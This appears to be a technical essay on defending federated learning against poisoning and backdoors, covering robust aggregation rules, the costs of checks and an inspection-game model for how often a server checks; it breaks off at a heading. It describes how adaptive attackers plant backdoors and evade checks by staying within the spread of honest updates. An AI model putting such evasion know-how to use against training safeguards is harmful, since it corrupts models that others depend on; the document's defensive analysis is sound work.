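# When a federated learning server should check for poisoning and what it should announce to attackers

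## The server's decisions and the ideas needed to state them

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the current model to many participants, called clients. Each client uses its own data to improve the model and returns only the change, called an update. The server then combines the updates into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where photos and typed messages make good training data but are often too private or too large to upload.

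By 2019 Google was using federated learning to train its Gboard keyboard and Apple was using it in iOS 13, according to Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. They call this the cross-device setting, as distinct from the cross-silo setting, in which two to a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. The server can identify a hospital, which takes part in round after round, but a phone will probably take part only once, and the server has no identifier for finding it again.

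Some clients may send harmful updates. The server can run defensive checks against them, but checks cost computation and sometimes accuracy, so somebody has to decide when they are worth running and whether to tell anyone about them. ("Server" in this field means the organisation that runs the machine as well as the machine.)

### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks its clients. If the clients are phones, it samples from those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program, run the program on their local data and send back the result. Once enough clients have reported, the server stops waiting for any stragglers, combines the results it has and applies the combined update to the shared model before the next round starts. According to Avent and colleagues, a training run on phones typically takes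 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round. Any decision about checking therefore comes up hundreds or thousands of times.

The standard way of combining is Federated Averaging, a weighted mean. If client k holds n_k of the n training examples and returns the model w_k, the new shared model is

w = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

A hospital with 600 of the 1,000 examples thus gets 60% of the weight in the average for every parameter. The rule is ten years old and still in use. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) applied it to tissue images spread over six clients, and the server sent the model to all six in every round.

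### What the server cannot see

An update is a long list of numbers with no record of how the client computed it. To verify that the client computed it correctly on real examples, the server would need the client's data and would have to repeat the training. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, pointed out that sending data for this purpose takes so much communication and computation that it defeats the point of distributing the work.

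In the ordinary case, the server holds the shared model after every round, each client's update and the identifiers of the clients that took part (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022, *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*). It can therefore compare updates with one another, but it cannot clean the training set or search it for planted examples, as engineers do when all the data sit in one place. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists a range of such defences that federated learning rules out.

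Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates, which makes comparing them harder. This protects clients' privacy from the server, but it also hides a poisoner's update. Avent and colleagues report that researchers have approximated one robust rule, the geometric median, under secure aggregation, but that for most rules, nobody yet knew whether an efficient version existed.

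The other difficulty is that honest clients' updates can differ widely, because one person's typing is not a fair sample of everyone's. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, concludes that such uneven data weaken the usual defences and make attacks harder to detect, since a skewed update no longer stands out.

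### Poisoning that lowers accuracy, and backdoors

Poisoning means sending harmful updates, or training on altered data, to damage the shared model or plant an error in it. Training on altered data also produces an altered update, so a defence that copes with arbitrary updates also copes with altered data, though one designed only for altered data may not cope with arbitrary updates. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) cites studies that found direct tampering with updates to be a more serious threat than altering data.

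The attacker's aim matters more than the route for the timing of checks. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. A server that tests the model on held-out examples may notice the drop but cannot tell who caused it. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. Overall accuracy stays high, so the same test does not reveal the backdoor.

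An attacker can also plant a backdoor quickly. Avent and colleagues describe work by Bhagoji and others in which an attacker with 10% of the devices planted one even though the server was running anomaly detectors. In other experiments, a single poisoned round was sometimes enough, and in one variant of federated learning the planted error then lasted for tens of rounds. A server that checks only occasionally can therefore miss the poisoned round, and a later check that finds nothing does not mean the model is clean.

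An attack can fall between these two aims. For example, an attacker might degrade the model for everyone except a small group, which resembles a backdoor in reverse. The distinction is still useful because a check that works well against one aim can be nearly worthless against the other.

An attacker may also be adaptive, which means it changes what it does, or when, in response to the defence. Adapting requires repeated access to training. A hospital has this because it takes part in nearly every round, while a single phone does not, though someone who controls many phones can get the same effect. Every client receives the current model at the start of each round it joins, so an attacker with regular access can follow training almost as closely as the server does.

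### Robust aggregation

Suppose five clients each send a single number: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. The mean is −3.2, so one client has reversed the direction of the update. The median is 1.0, close to what the other four clients sent. Rules like the median that limit the influence of outlying updates are called robust aggregation.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that if a server combines updates using any fixed weighted sum, including the mean, one bad client can steer the result to any value. Researchers call such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may send anything.

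Real updates have millions of coordinates, and there are several ways to extend the idea to them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two that work on each coordinate separately, the median and the trimmed mean. To compute the trimmed mean, the server discards a fixed share of the values from the top and bottom and averages the rest. Trimming 20% from each end of the five numbers removes −20 and 1.1 and leaves an average of 0.97.

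Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, treats each update as a whole. The server assumes that at most f of its n clients are bad, adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the single update with the smallest total. With five clients and f = 1, the server counts two neighbours for each update. The two updates of 1.0 have totals of 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 have totals of 0.02, and −20 has a total of about 878, so the server keeps 1.0. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so with five clients the server can tolerate at most one attacker. It also requires honest updates to agree fairly closely. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) takes up a variant called MultiKrum.

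These defenses have drawbacks besides the computing time they take. If the −20 were instead an honest update of 3.0 from a hospital whose patients are unlike the others', the mean would be 1.4 but the median would still be 1.0. Using the median would therefore give that hospital's patients almost no influence on the model. A server that uses the median in every round has this problem in every round, even if there is no attacker.

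There is also a floor under what any rule can achieve. For a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones), Yin and colleagues showed that with m clients holding n examples each, a fraction α of them bad, the error cannot fall below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

If there are 100 clients with 10,000 examples each, and a tenth of the clients are attackers, both terms equal 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the floor, ignoring constants. With 10,000 clients and the same proportion of attackers, the second term falls to 0.0001, but the first term, which the attackers add, stays at 0.001.

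The theorems don't settle how well the rules work in practice. Avent and colleagues cite experiments by Fang and others in which several robust rules did little against poisoned updates, and they note that the proofs' assumptions often fail in federated learning. Lyu and colleagues add that researchers developed most of these rules against untargeted attacks and had not tested them on backdoors.

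### The problem as Lyu and colleagues stated it

Here, a check is any computationally demanding defensive step that the server may run in a round, such as robust aggregation or a test of individual updates. Most researchers study which check works best. In a four-sentence paragraph on future work, Lyu and colleagues instead suggested studying when to use defences and when to announce deterrence measures. They reasoned that checks add to the server's computation, and that different checks work against different attacks and require different amounts of computation. They thought game theory was promising for this problem but did not specify players, payoffs or an equilibrium.

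Choosing how often to check for poisoning calls for game theory because attackers can adapt to the server's choice. An attacker who works out that the server checks every tenth round will attack in the other nine. The best rate of checking therefore depends on what attackers do, which depends in turn on the rate of checking. Ordinary faults, such as a bug in how a phone prepares its data, don't depend on the rate of checking. For those, a server could choose a rate by estimating their frequency and comparing the damage with the resources that checking uses.

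Taken apart, the problem contains seven choices.

- How often to check. The natural model is the inspection game, between an inspector who pays to check and someone who may break a rule.
- From which round to start removing clients. The server may first spend a monitoring period observing clients and removing none.
- On what schedule to check, given that an attacker may wait for a quiet stretch.
- Which check to use, given that an attacker may learn to get round it.
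- Which clients to audit. An audit is a check aimed at particular clients, after which the server may penalise or exclude them.
- What the penalty should be.
- What to announce. A deterrence announcement is a public statement about checks or penalties, made so that attackers decide not to attack.

The choices constrain one another. Excluding a phone has little effect if it would never have returned anyway. Plain secure aggregation leaves the server with no individual updates to audit. If the server publishes a timetable of its checks, the attacker also learns which rounds are safe to poison.

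### Nash equilibrium and commitment in a small example

A game with two players and two actions each illustrates all the concepts that recur in this subject. The owners of a food truck and a drinks cart work in the same town, and every morning each chooses to sell at either the harbour or the station. The cart owner depends on customers from the truck's queue, earning 2 next to the truck and nothing elsewhere. The truck owner also sells drinks, so she would rather be alone, especially at the station, where all her profit comes from drinks. In each cell below, the first number is the truck owner's daily profit and the second is the cart owner's.

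| | Cart at harbour | Cart at station |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at harbour | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Truck at station | 6, 0 | 0, 2 |

If both owners choose at the same moment, no pair of fixed pitches is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only her own. If both are at the harbour, the truck owner does better by moving to the station. The cart owner then does better by following her, the truck owner by going back to the harbour, and the cycle repeats.

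The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player picks among actions at random with set probabilities. If the truck owner goes to the harbour with probability x, the cart owner expects 2x there and 2(1 − x) at the station. The cart owner is willing to randomise only when these are equal, at x = 1/2. If the cart owner goes to the harbour with probability y, the truck owner expects 4 − 2y at the harbour and 6y at the station, which are equal when y = 1/2. So each player chooses either place with probability 1/2, and the truck owner averages 3. Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs, which produces odd results when one of the players is an inspector.

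If the truck owner moves first, declaring her plan and binding herself to it, the game becomes a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment and picks the best response. Committing to a fixed pitch leaves her worse off, because the cart owner will go to the same pitch. She then makes 2 at the harbour or 0 at the station, compared with 3 without commitment.

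The truck owner can gain by committing to a mixture. Suppose she announces that she will be at the harbour on 51% of days, chosen at random. The cart owner expects 1.02 at the harbour and 0.98 at the station, so he goes to the harbour every day. The truck owner then averages 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 6 = 3.96. She behaves almost exactly as she did in the Nash equilibrium but earns nearly a third more, because the cart owner knows her odds and has stopped randomising.

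As she moves from 51% towards 50%, her average approaches 4. At exactly 50% the cart owner is indifferent, and the usual definition of the solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) states. If he broke the tie the other way, she would average 2, and at 49% she would get 1.96. A leader who is slightly wrong about the follower's payoffs can end up with the much lower average, so in practice it makes sense to give up a little profit for a margin of safety.

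*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) explains that in other games too, a leader who can commit to a mixture always does at least as well as in her best Nash equilibrium, since she can commit to her part of it. It also explains that a leader restricted to fixed actions may do better or worse than in that equilibrium. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives an example in which committing to a fixed action is enough to help the leader.

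All of this depends on the leader being unable to go back on the commitment. The truck owner will be tempted to break hers. Once the cart owner has settled at the harbour, she would earn 6 on any day she went to the station and only 2 at the harbour, but the random draw sends her to the harbour on about half of the days. If she cheats often enough for him to notice, he stops believing the declared odds and the two go back to tossing coins. A server that publishes its checking rate faces the same temptation, with the attacker as follower, because it saves money on every check it skips. If it keeps the rate secret, it is playing the simultaneous game, at least until attackers have watched enough rounds to work out the rate.

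## Estimating what attacks and checks cost

A server needs four numbers to choose a checking rate, whether or not it publishes that rate. The first two are the probabilities that an attack succeeds, r_A if the server skips the check and r_D if it runs the check. The difference, Δ = r_A − r_D, is how much the check reduces the attack's chance of success. The other two are c_A, the attacker's cost of attacking, and c_D, the server's cost of checking.

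c_D, c_A, r_D and r_A must all refer to the same stretch of training. If the server decides round by round, c_D is the cost of checking one round and r_A is the chance that poisoning one round does the damage. The server can measure most of c_D directly, but it has to estimate r_A and r_D by simulating attacks, and c_A is largely a guess about the attacker's budget.

### Computing time

Norm-bounding is one of the checks that need the least computation. The server measures the length of each update and shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ, so one of n clients can move an equal-weight average by at most τ/n. This takes time proportional to n. The median and the trimmed mean take time proportional to n log n because the server must sort n values for every parameter.

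Krum and similar methods compare every pair of updates across all the model's parameters, and n updates make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 50 clients to 5,000 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to about 12.5 million, which is roughly ten thousand times as much work. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) judged that Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean require too much computation to use with 5,000 updates per round.

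These growth rates can be misleading when a server has few clients. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports the time per round for seven rules on identical hardware. Krum was the fastest at 7.1 milliseconds, and the coordinate-wise median took 29.4. Bulyan, which uses Krum to pick candidates and then trims them coordinate by coordinate, was the slowest at 401.9. With a dozen hospitals as clients, any of these delays would be very short compared with the time spent training.

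Other checks use data that the server holds to test each update. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes loss-based rejection, in which the server calculates the model's error with and without an update and drops the updates that increase it. That takes at least one pass over the test data per client. With 1,000 test examples, 50 clients require 50,000 predictions per round and 5,000 clients require 5 million. Under a rule called FLTrust, the server avoids these separate passes by training one update of its own on a small dataset and giving more weight to clients whose updates resemble it.

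Either way, the server needs suitable data of its own, which *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) lists as a strong assumption behind many robust rules. c_D should include the one-off expense of gathering and labelling a test set, spread over the rounds in which the server uses it.

### Accuracy and honest clients lost

c_D should also include the accuracy lost to a check when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6%, matching their figure elsewhere for training without an attack, so the rules themselves appear to cause the shortfalls below.

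| Rule | Server's work grows with | Accuracy in Shejwalkar and colleagues | Time per round in *SpectralKrum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | n | 86.6% | – |
| Norm-bounding | n | 86.6% | – |
| Trimmed mean | n log n | 86.6% | – |
| Median | n log n | 84.2% | 29.4 ms |
| Multi-Krum | n² | 86.2% | 8.2 ms |
| Bulyan | n² | 81.1% | 401.9 ms |
| Krum | n² | 46.9% | 7.1 ms |

The two measured columns come from different experiments, so they show the kinds of cost involved but shouldn't be added up. Krum was the fastest rule in one experiment but lost 40 points of accuracy in the other, probably because it keeps only one client's update, and one client's photographs may cover only a few of the ten classes.

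Multi-Krum loses much less accuracy because it averages the m updates that lie closest to their neighbours. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies training among a few hospitals, sets m = n − f, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers the server wants to tolerate. The rule then leaves out f clients in every round, even when nobody attacks. With ten hospitals and f = 2, each round without an attack leaves out two honest hospitals, and a hospital with unusual patients may be left out every time.

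Overall accuracy can hide this loss, because a small hospital contributes few test cases. A server can measure it by running the rule on rounds in which it trusts every client. It should count how often the rule drops each client, then compare the model's accuracy on each client's own data with and without the rule.

Robust rules also tolerate few attackers, if any, in small groups. Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, so it can tolerate one attacker among ten hospitals and none among six.

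### When the server cannot see the updates

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot sort values, compare pairs or test clients one at a time, and none of the checks above works without modification. The server could ask each client to shrink its own update before sending it, but an attacker who controls the device can ignore the request.

The alternative is to run the check inside the encryption, which changes how long the check takes and sometimes requires a different check. *Lancelot* (2024) describes a system built on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without reading them. The coordinate-wise median didn't suit the encryption, so the system uses a distance-based substitute that keeps the model of one "median" client. *PRoVeFL* (2026) compares four checks inside a privacy-preserving protocol with 10 to 200 clients.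 Measuring the length of updates stayed fast even at 200 clients, and the trimmed mean remained practical, but Krum's pairwise comparisons were too slow with many clients. A server therefore can't base c_D on timings from unencrypted updates, where Krum was the fastest rule.

Lyu and colleagues warn that homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, in which several machines compute jointly on hidden data, may require too many resources for large federations.

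How often the problem arises depends on the software. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the protections that 14 federated learning platforms offer. Four of the nine industrial platforms support secure aggregation, and three of the other five support homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation, which can also hide updates. Only three of the 14 offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan.

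### How likely an undefended system is to fail

Researchers long estimated r_A under conditions that favoured the attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that studies of untargeted poisoning typically used 50 to 100 clients, gave the attacker control of 20% to 50% of them, and had every client take part in every round. They set out to repeat such tests under the conditions of real phone-based systems.

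The study considers two kinds of attacker. One can alter the data on a phone but cannot break into the training software or see the model. The other has broken into the phone, sees the model whenever the server selects that phone, and can send any update. The second attacker does more damage per phone but needs much deeper access, so the study sets the realistic limit at 0.01% of clients compromised this way, compared with 0.1% for the attacker who only alters data. The experiments used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 selected per round. The three datasets were photographs (CIFAR10), handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and shopping records (Purchase).

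Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, with plain averaging and no defence, altered data on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase. Direct tampering by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9% and 76.4%. For FEMNIST, their introduction gives a drop of 10 points from direct tampering, but their results section gives about 2. With norm-bounding or a more elaborate robust rule, the loss stayed below one point in most settings, even when the attacker held 1% of clients. They concluded that undefended systems of this kind were already hard to poison, contrary to what most researchers believed, and that defences needing little computation were enough.

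Estimating r_A from these results requires a definition of success. If success means a loss of at least five points, direct tampering failed on CIFAR10 but succeeded on Purchase. A nine-point loss from one phone in ten thousand is hard to reconcile with the description of plain averaging as highly robust.

Random selection provides most of the protection. If 0.01% of a very large population of phones is compromised and the server picks 50 per round, a compromised phone appears in about one round in 200. If the server picks 5,000, at least one appears in 39% of rounds. The larger round is much more dangerous under plain averaging, which puts no limit on how far a single update can pull the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues noted this exception, but their main experiments used at most 50 clients per round, although they put real rounds at up to 5,000. Norm-bounding largely removes the problem,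 since one phone among 5,000 can then move the average by at most τ/5,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting how many examples each client contributes worked well against an attacker who can only alter data, and this limit adds almost no overhead.

For federations of hospitals or banks, they reported that altered data had no effect even on plain averaging. They did not test direct tampering there but argued that it is unlikely, because these organisations have contracts with one another and maintain their software professionally. This argument applies to c_A, not to r_A if a member does turn hostile.

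### What later work confirms

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the research literature, but their findings on backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues had left out, were more worrying. They ran six backdoor attacks against averaging with no defense. Of the 100 clients, 1% to 10% were malicious, and ten were selected at random in each round. In the realistic version of the experiment, data were uneven, some devices were slow and some connections failed. They averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training instead of measuring it once at the end.

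Several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets under idealised conditions, but under realistic conditions the results depended on the task. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others did poorly. On Purchase100, another attack succeeded at one particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which any operator would notice. Several attacks still planted their backdoors reliably on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

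The newer evidence supports the claim that laboratory tests exaggerate poisoning, but not treating r_A as negligible. Chen and colleagues also did not repeat the 2021 experiments. They gave attackers at least 1% of clients, a hundred times the earlier limit for direct tampering, and omitted their untargeted results from the paper as incomplete.

One of their arguments for low risk is also weaker than it looks. They calculate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But that is the chance that the server picks one particular client all five times. If an attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the server picks at least one of them in a given round 67% of the time, and in all five rounds about 13% of the time.

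A server should therefore estimate r_A on its own model, with its own number of clients per round. It can save a copy of the model partway through training, simulate an attack in the next round, continue training and see whether the damage remains at the end. Repeating this many times gives a rate. Backdoors and untargeted poisoning need separate estimates.

### What the attacker pays

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and break into costs about $25. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 0.01% of them would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million. Some attack studies assumed the attacker controls 25%, which would take 250 million phones and more than $6 billion. Renting phones that someone else has already hacked may be cheaper, but the attacker must still evade security software and keep up with changes to the app.

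The attacker also gives up other uses of the same phones and engineers. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the attacker could use them to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud instead. If either pays better, c_A should include the forgone profit, and poisoning may not be worth doing even when it would work.

Staff at a hospital that already belongs to a federation can attack it without buying phones. They need only the skill to tamper with an update, and the main deterrent is the consequences of being caught. An outsider would first have to hack the hospital and stay inside its systems for a long time. Because the attack cost c_A differs so much between these cases, the server's operator should set it for the plausible attacker with the lowest cost, and account separately for any penalty that applies only if the attacker is caught.

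### Why a fixed attack makes a check look better

To estimate r_D, the server repeats the simulated attacks with the check running. The easy way is to take a published attack and count how often it gets through. But an attacker who knows about the check will choose something else. If r_D(a) is the success rate of attack a against the check, the relevant number is

r_D = max over a of r_D(a)

A test of one attack can only equal this or fall below it.

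Suppose a blunt attack succeeds 80% of the time without the check and 5% with it, while a quieter attack succeeds 50% of the time without the check and 20% with it. A server that tests only the blunt attack will record r_D = 0.05 and Δ = 0.75. If it checks every round, attackers will switch to the quieter attack and succeed four times as often as the server expects.

Published evaluations are prone to this mistake. In the *SpectralKrum* experiments, most robust rules coped well with clients that simply reversed the direction of their updates. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that 40% used simplistic attacks and about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist poisoning anyway. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that rules such as Krum and the median handle crude attacks well, but that later attacks get past them by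 staying within the normal spread of honest updates. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a weakness in every defence it examined, and its new attack did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones.

A fairer test has a team try to beat the check. The server's operator fixes the check and its thresholds, then tells the team how it works. The team controls a realistic share of clients, which the server selects at random as usual, and may change its attack after each trial. An algorithm that learns to attack can replace the team. Once the team or algorithm has found its best attack, the operator measures that attack's success rate on fresh runs, because the best result from many attempts is partly due to luck. If 20 of 100 fresh runs succeed, the estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, so the true rate for that attack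 could easily be 0.15 or 0.25.

The assumptions about the attacker matter as much as the number of runs. Khan and colleagues normally let the attacker control 20% of clients and see every honest update, whereas Chen and colleagues let it control at most 10% and see no honest updates. A server that takes r_D from one paper and r_A from the other is subtracting results for two different attackers. Even a careful test gives only a lower bound, since a real attacker may find a stronger attack that the team missed.

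### A running example in one unit

The following illustrative numbers don't describe any particular system. Because r_A is far higher than the results for phones suggest, the numbers better fit an attacker with regular access, such as a member of a small federation.

| Number | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | 0.8 | An attack succeeds 80% of the time without the check |
| r_D | 0.2 | It succeeds 20% of the time with the check |
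| c_A | 0.3 | Attacking costs 30% of what a success is worth |
| c_D | 0.12 | Checking costs 12% of what a success is worth |

The two probabilities are for the blunt attack when the server doesn't check and the quiet attack when it does. This slightly overrates the attacker, who must choose an attack before knowing whether the server will check, so the estimate is conservative.

Costs are measured relative to the damage from one successful attack. If that damage is $10,000, a check costs $1,200 and an attack costs $3,000. The $1,200 might consist of $200 for computing, $700 for lost accuracy and $300 for the harm to honest clients whose updates the check excludes.

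Using one unit for everything assumes that the server can put a dollar value on a point of accuracy, or on worse predictions for one hospital's patients, as it can on computing time. It also assumes that a successful attack is worth as much to the attacker as it costs the server. That might be true of a rival who wins the customers the server loses, but a vandal may value the damage at much less. If the attacker gains only $5,000 from a success, c_A is 0.6 when measured against that gain, and if the gain is below $3,750, an attack doesn't pay even when the server never checks. Both sides must also care only about averages, so that an 80% chance of losing $10,000 is as bad as losing $8,000 for certain. A hospital that could not survive one serious failure would value checking more.

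With these four numbers, an attacker expects 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 from a round without a check and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 from a round with one. The server saves Δ = 0.6 by checking a round under attack, five times the 0.12 it wastes by checking any other round. If it always checks, attackers stay away and it wastes 0.12 every round, but if it stops checking, they come back.

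## Setting how often to check

In the running example, neither always checking nor never checking is a stable strategy, so the server has to check at random with some chosen probability. This is an inspection game, which game theorists have studied since the arms-control research of the 1960s. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

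*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) applies such a game to poisoning. Vehicles broadcast short safety messages with their position, speed and acceleration, and jointly train a model to recognise falsified ones. An attacker poisons the training data so that the model accepts some falsified messages as genuine. The network has no central server, since each vehicle averages its model with its neighbours' models. But the game only needs someone to decide whether to run the defence, and here the server can make that decision.

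### Payoffs and best responses

The server decides whether to check and the attacker decides whether to attack, each without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists the server's payoff first.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A | −c_D, 0 |
| No check | −r_A, r_A − c_A | 0, 0 |

The attacker's reward is the probability that the attack succeeds, and the server loses the same amount. In the running example, attacking an unchecked round gives the server −0.8 and the attacker 0.5. Attacking a checked round gives the server −0.32 and the attacker −0.1.

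The attacker should attack whenever the chance of success exceeds c_A. That chance is r_D if the server checks and r_A if it doesn't. A server that expects an attack should check if c_D is less than Δ, but a server that expects no attack should never check, because it would incur c_D and prevent nothing. So a server that always checks and an attacker that never attacks can be in equilibrium only if c_D is zero.

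Comparing the costs with these thresholds gives four regions.

| Situation | Costs | Server | Attacker | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking pays even against a check | c_A < r_D, c_D < Δ | Checks | Attacks | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A |
| The check costs more than it saves | c_A < r_A, c_D > Δ | Doesn't check | Attacks | −r_A, r_A − c_A |
| Attacking never pays | c_A > r_A | Doesn't check | Doesn't attack | 0, 0 |
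| Attacking pays only without a check | r_D < c_A < r_A, c_D < Δ | Randomises | Randomises | −p_A · r_A, 0 |

With c_A = 0.3, between 0.2 and 0.8, and c_D = 0.12, well below 0.6, the running example belongs in the last row.

### Deriving the two probabilities

As with the food truck and the drinks cart, each side randomises only if its two actions are equally good. Suppose the attacker attacks with probability p_A. The server then loses p_A · r_D + c_D if it checks and p_A · r_A if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives p_A · (r_A − r_D) = c_D, so

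p_A = c_D / Δ

Now suppose the server checks with probability p_D. An attack succeeds with probability p_D · r_D + (1 − p_D) · r_A, which simplifies to r_A − p_D · Δ. The attacker breaks even when this equals c_A, so

p_D = (r_A − c_A) / Δ

In the running example p_D = 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and p_A = 0.12/0.6, or 20%. The server spends 0.10 per round on checks. Attackers strike in 20% of rounds and succeed 30% of the time, which costs another 0.06, so the server's payoff is −0.16. If a successful attack does $10,000 of damage, that comes to $1,600 per round. The attacker averages zero. (The server would lose only 0.12 if it checked every round and attackers could count on that, but this takes a commitment, which the simultaneous game doesn't allow.)

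The 20% figure is the attack rate at which the server has no reason to change what it does. An attacker who does equally well whether or not it attacks has no reason to choose that rate over any other. But if attackers struck in 30% of rounds, the server would do better to check every time, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. So 20% is best read as a long-run average that both sides might settle around, though the derivation doesn't guarantee that they will.

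### How the costs move the two rates

Each side's probability depends on the other side's costs, which leads to some strange results.

| Change to the running example | Server checks | Attacker attacks | Server's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 20% | −0.16 |
| c_D doubles to 0.24 | 83% | 40% | −0.32 |
| c_A rises to 0.5 | 50% | 20% | −0.16 |
| r_D falls to 0.1 | 71% | 17% | −0.14 |

If the cost of a check doubles, in equilibrium the server checks exactly as often as before, and attacks double. The checking rate has to keep the attacker at break-even, and the attacker's payoff doesn't depend on what a check costs the server. The server will keep running the more expensive checks only if there are more attacks for them to stop.

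Raising the attack cost c_A neither reduces attacks nor benefits the server until c_A passes 0.8, when attacks stop altogether. If c_A rises from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, the server can keep the attacker at break-even with fewer checks, which saves 0.04 per round. But half of all attacks then succeed instead of 30%, and the server loses the same 0.04 to the additional successful attacks.

I would not conclude from this that hardening phones against intruders is pointless.

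That result assumes the server responds by cutting its checks from 83% of rounds to 50%. If it kept checking 83% of rounds after c_A rose to 0.5, attacks would still succeed only 30% of the time and would no longer be worthwhile. The table also compares situations after both sides have finished adapting. Just after checks become more expensive, attackers may continue at the old rate for a while, and a server that wants to save money should check less during that time.

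### How far an error in c_A throws off the rate

The server's own cost is the one it knows best, yet c_D doesn't appear in the formula for p_D. The attacker's cost does, and c_A is largely a guess. If attacking costs $2,000 instead of $3,000, c_A falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and

p_D = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1

The server should then check every round. An error of 0.01 in c_A changes p_D by 0.01/Δ, which is about 1.7 percentage points here. A weaker check makes Δ smaller, so the same error changes p_D by more.

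At c_A = 0.2, the example is also at the boundary of another region. Just below that value, the attacker gains from attacking even when the server checks, and the server's loss jumps from 0.16 to 0.32. Sagduyu and colleagues point out these sharp transitions near r_D and r_A. An error in r_D can have the same effect, and tests of a check tend to underestimate r_D. If the true r_D is 0.3, p_D is again 1.

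Overestimating c_A hurts the server more than underestimating it. Suppose the server checks 83% of rounds and attackers know this. If c_A is actually 0.35, they stay away and the server loses only 0.10 from checking. If c_A is 0.25, attackers gain 0.05 on average from each attack, so they attack every round and the server loses 0.40. It therefore makes sense to round the checking rate up. Checking 95% of rounds raises the loss from checking to 0.114 and makes attacks unprofitable for anyone whose c_A is above 0.23.

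### When the attacker's gain differs from the server's loss

So far a successful attack has been worth as much to the attacker as it costs the server. Let the attacker instead gain G and the server lose L, with c_A and c_D now in dollars. The same two steps give

p_D = (r_A − c_A/G) / Δ

p_A = c_D / (L · Δ)

These hold if c_A lies between G · r_D and G · r_A and c_D is below L · Δ. With the usual costs of $3,000 per attack and $1,200 per check, if an attacker gains only $5,000 from a success, the server can hold them at break-even by checking 33% of rounds. If the gain is $15,000, the server has to check every round.

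The formula for p_D does not include L, the loss from a successful attack, so a federation of hospitals that would lose $50,000 should apparently check no more often than one that would lose $10,000. The attack rate is 4% at the higher loss and 20% at the lower one, and the expected loss is c_D · r_A/Δ, or $1,600 per round, in both cases.

This is hard to believe as a forecast, because it requires attackers to know how much the server stands to lose and to hold back accordingly. Some attackers, such as a vandal or an employee with a grudge, may ignore the odds. If they poison more than a fraction c_D/(L · Δ) of the rounds, the server should check every round whatever the other attackers do. That threshold is 20% when L is $10,000 but 4% when L is $50,000, so a server with more to lose does have a reason to check more.

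### The vehicle simulation

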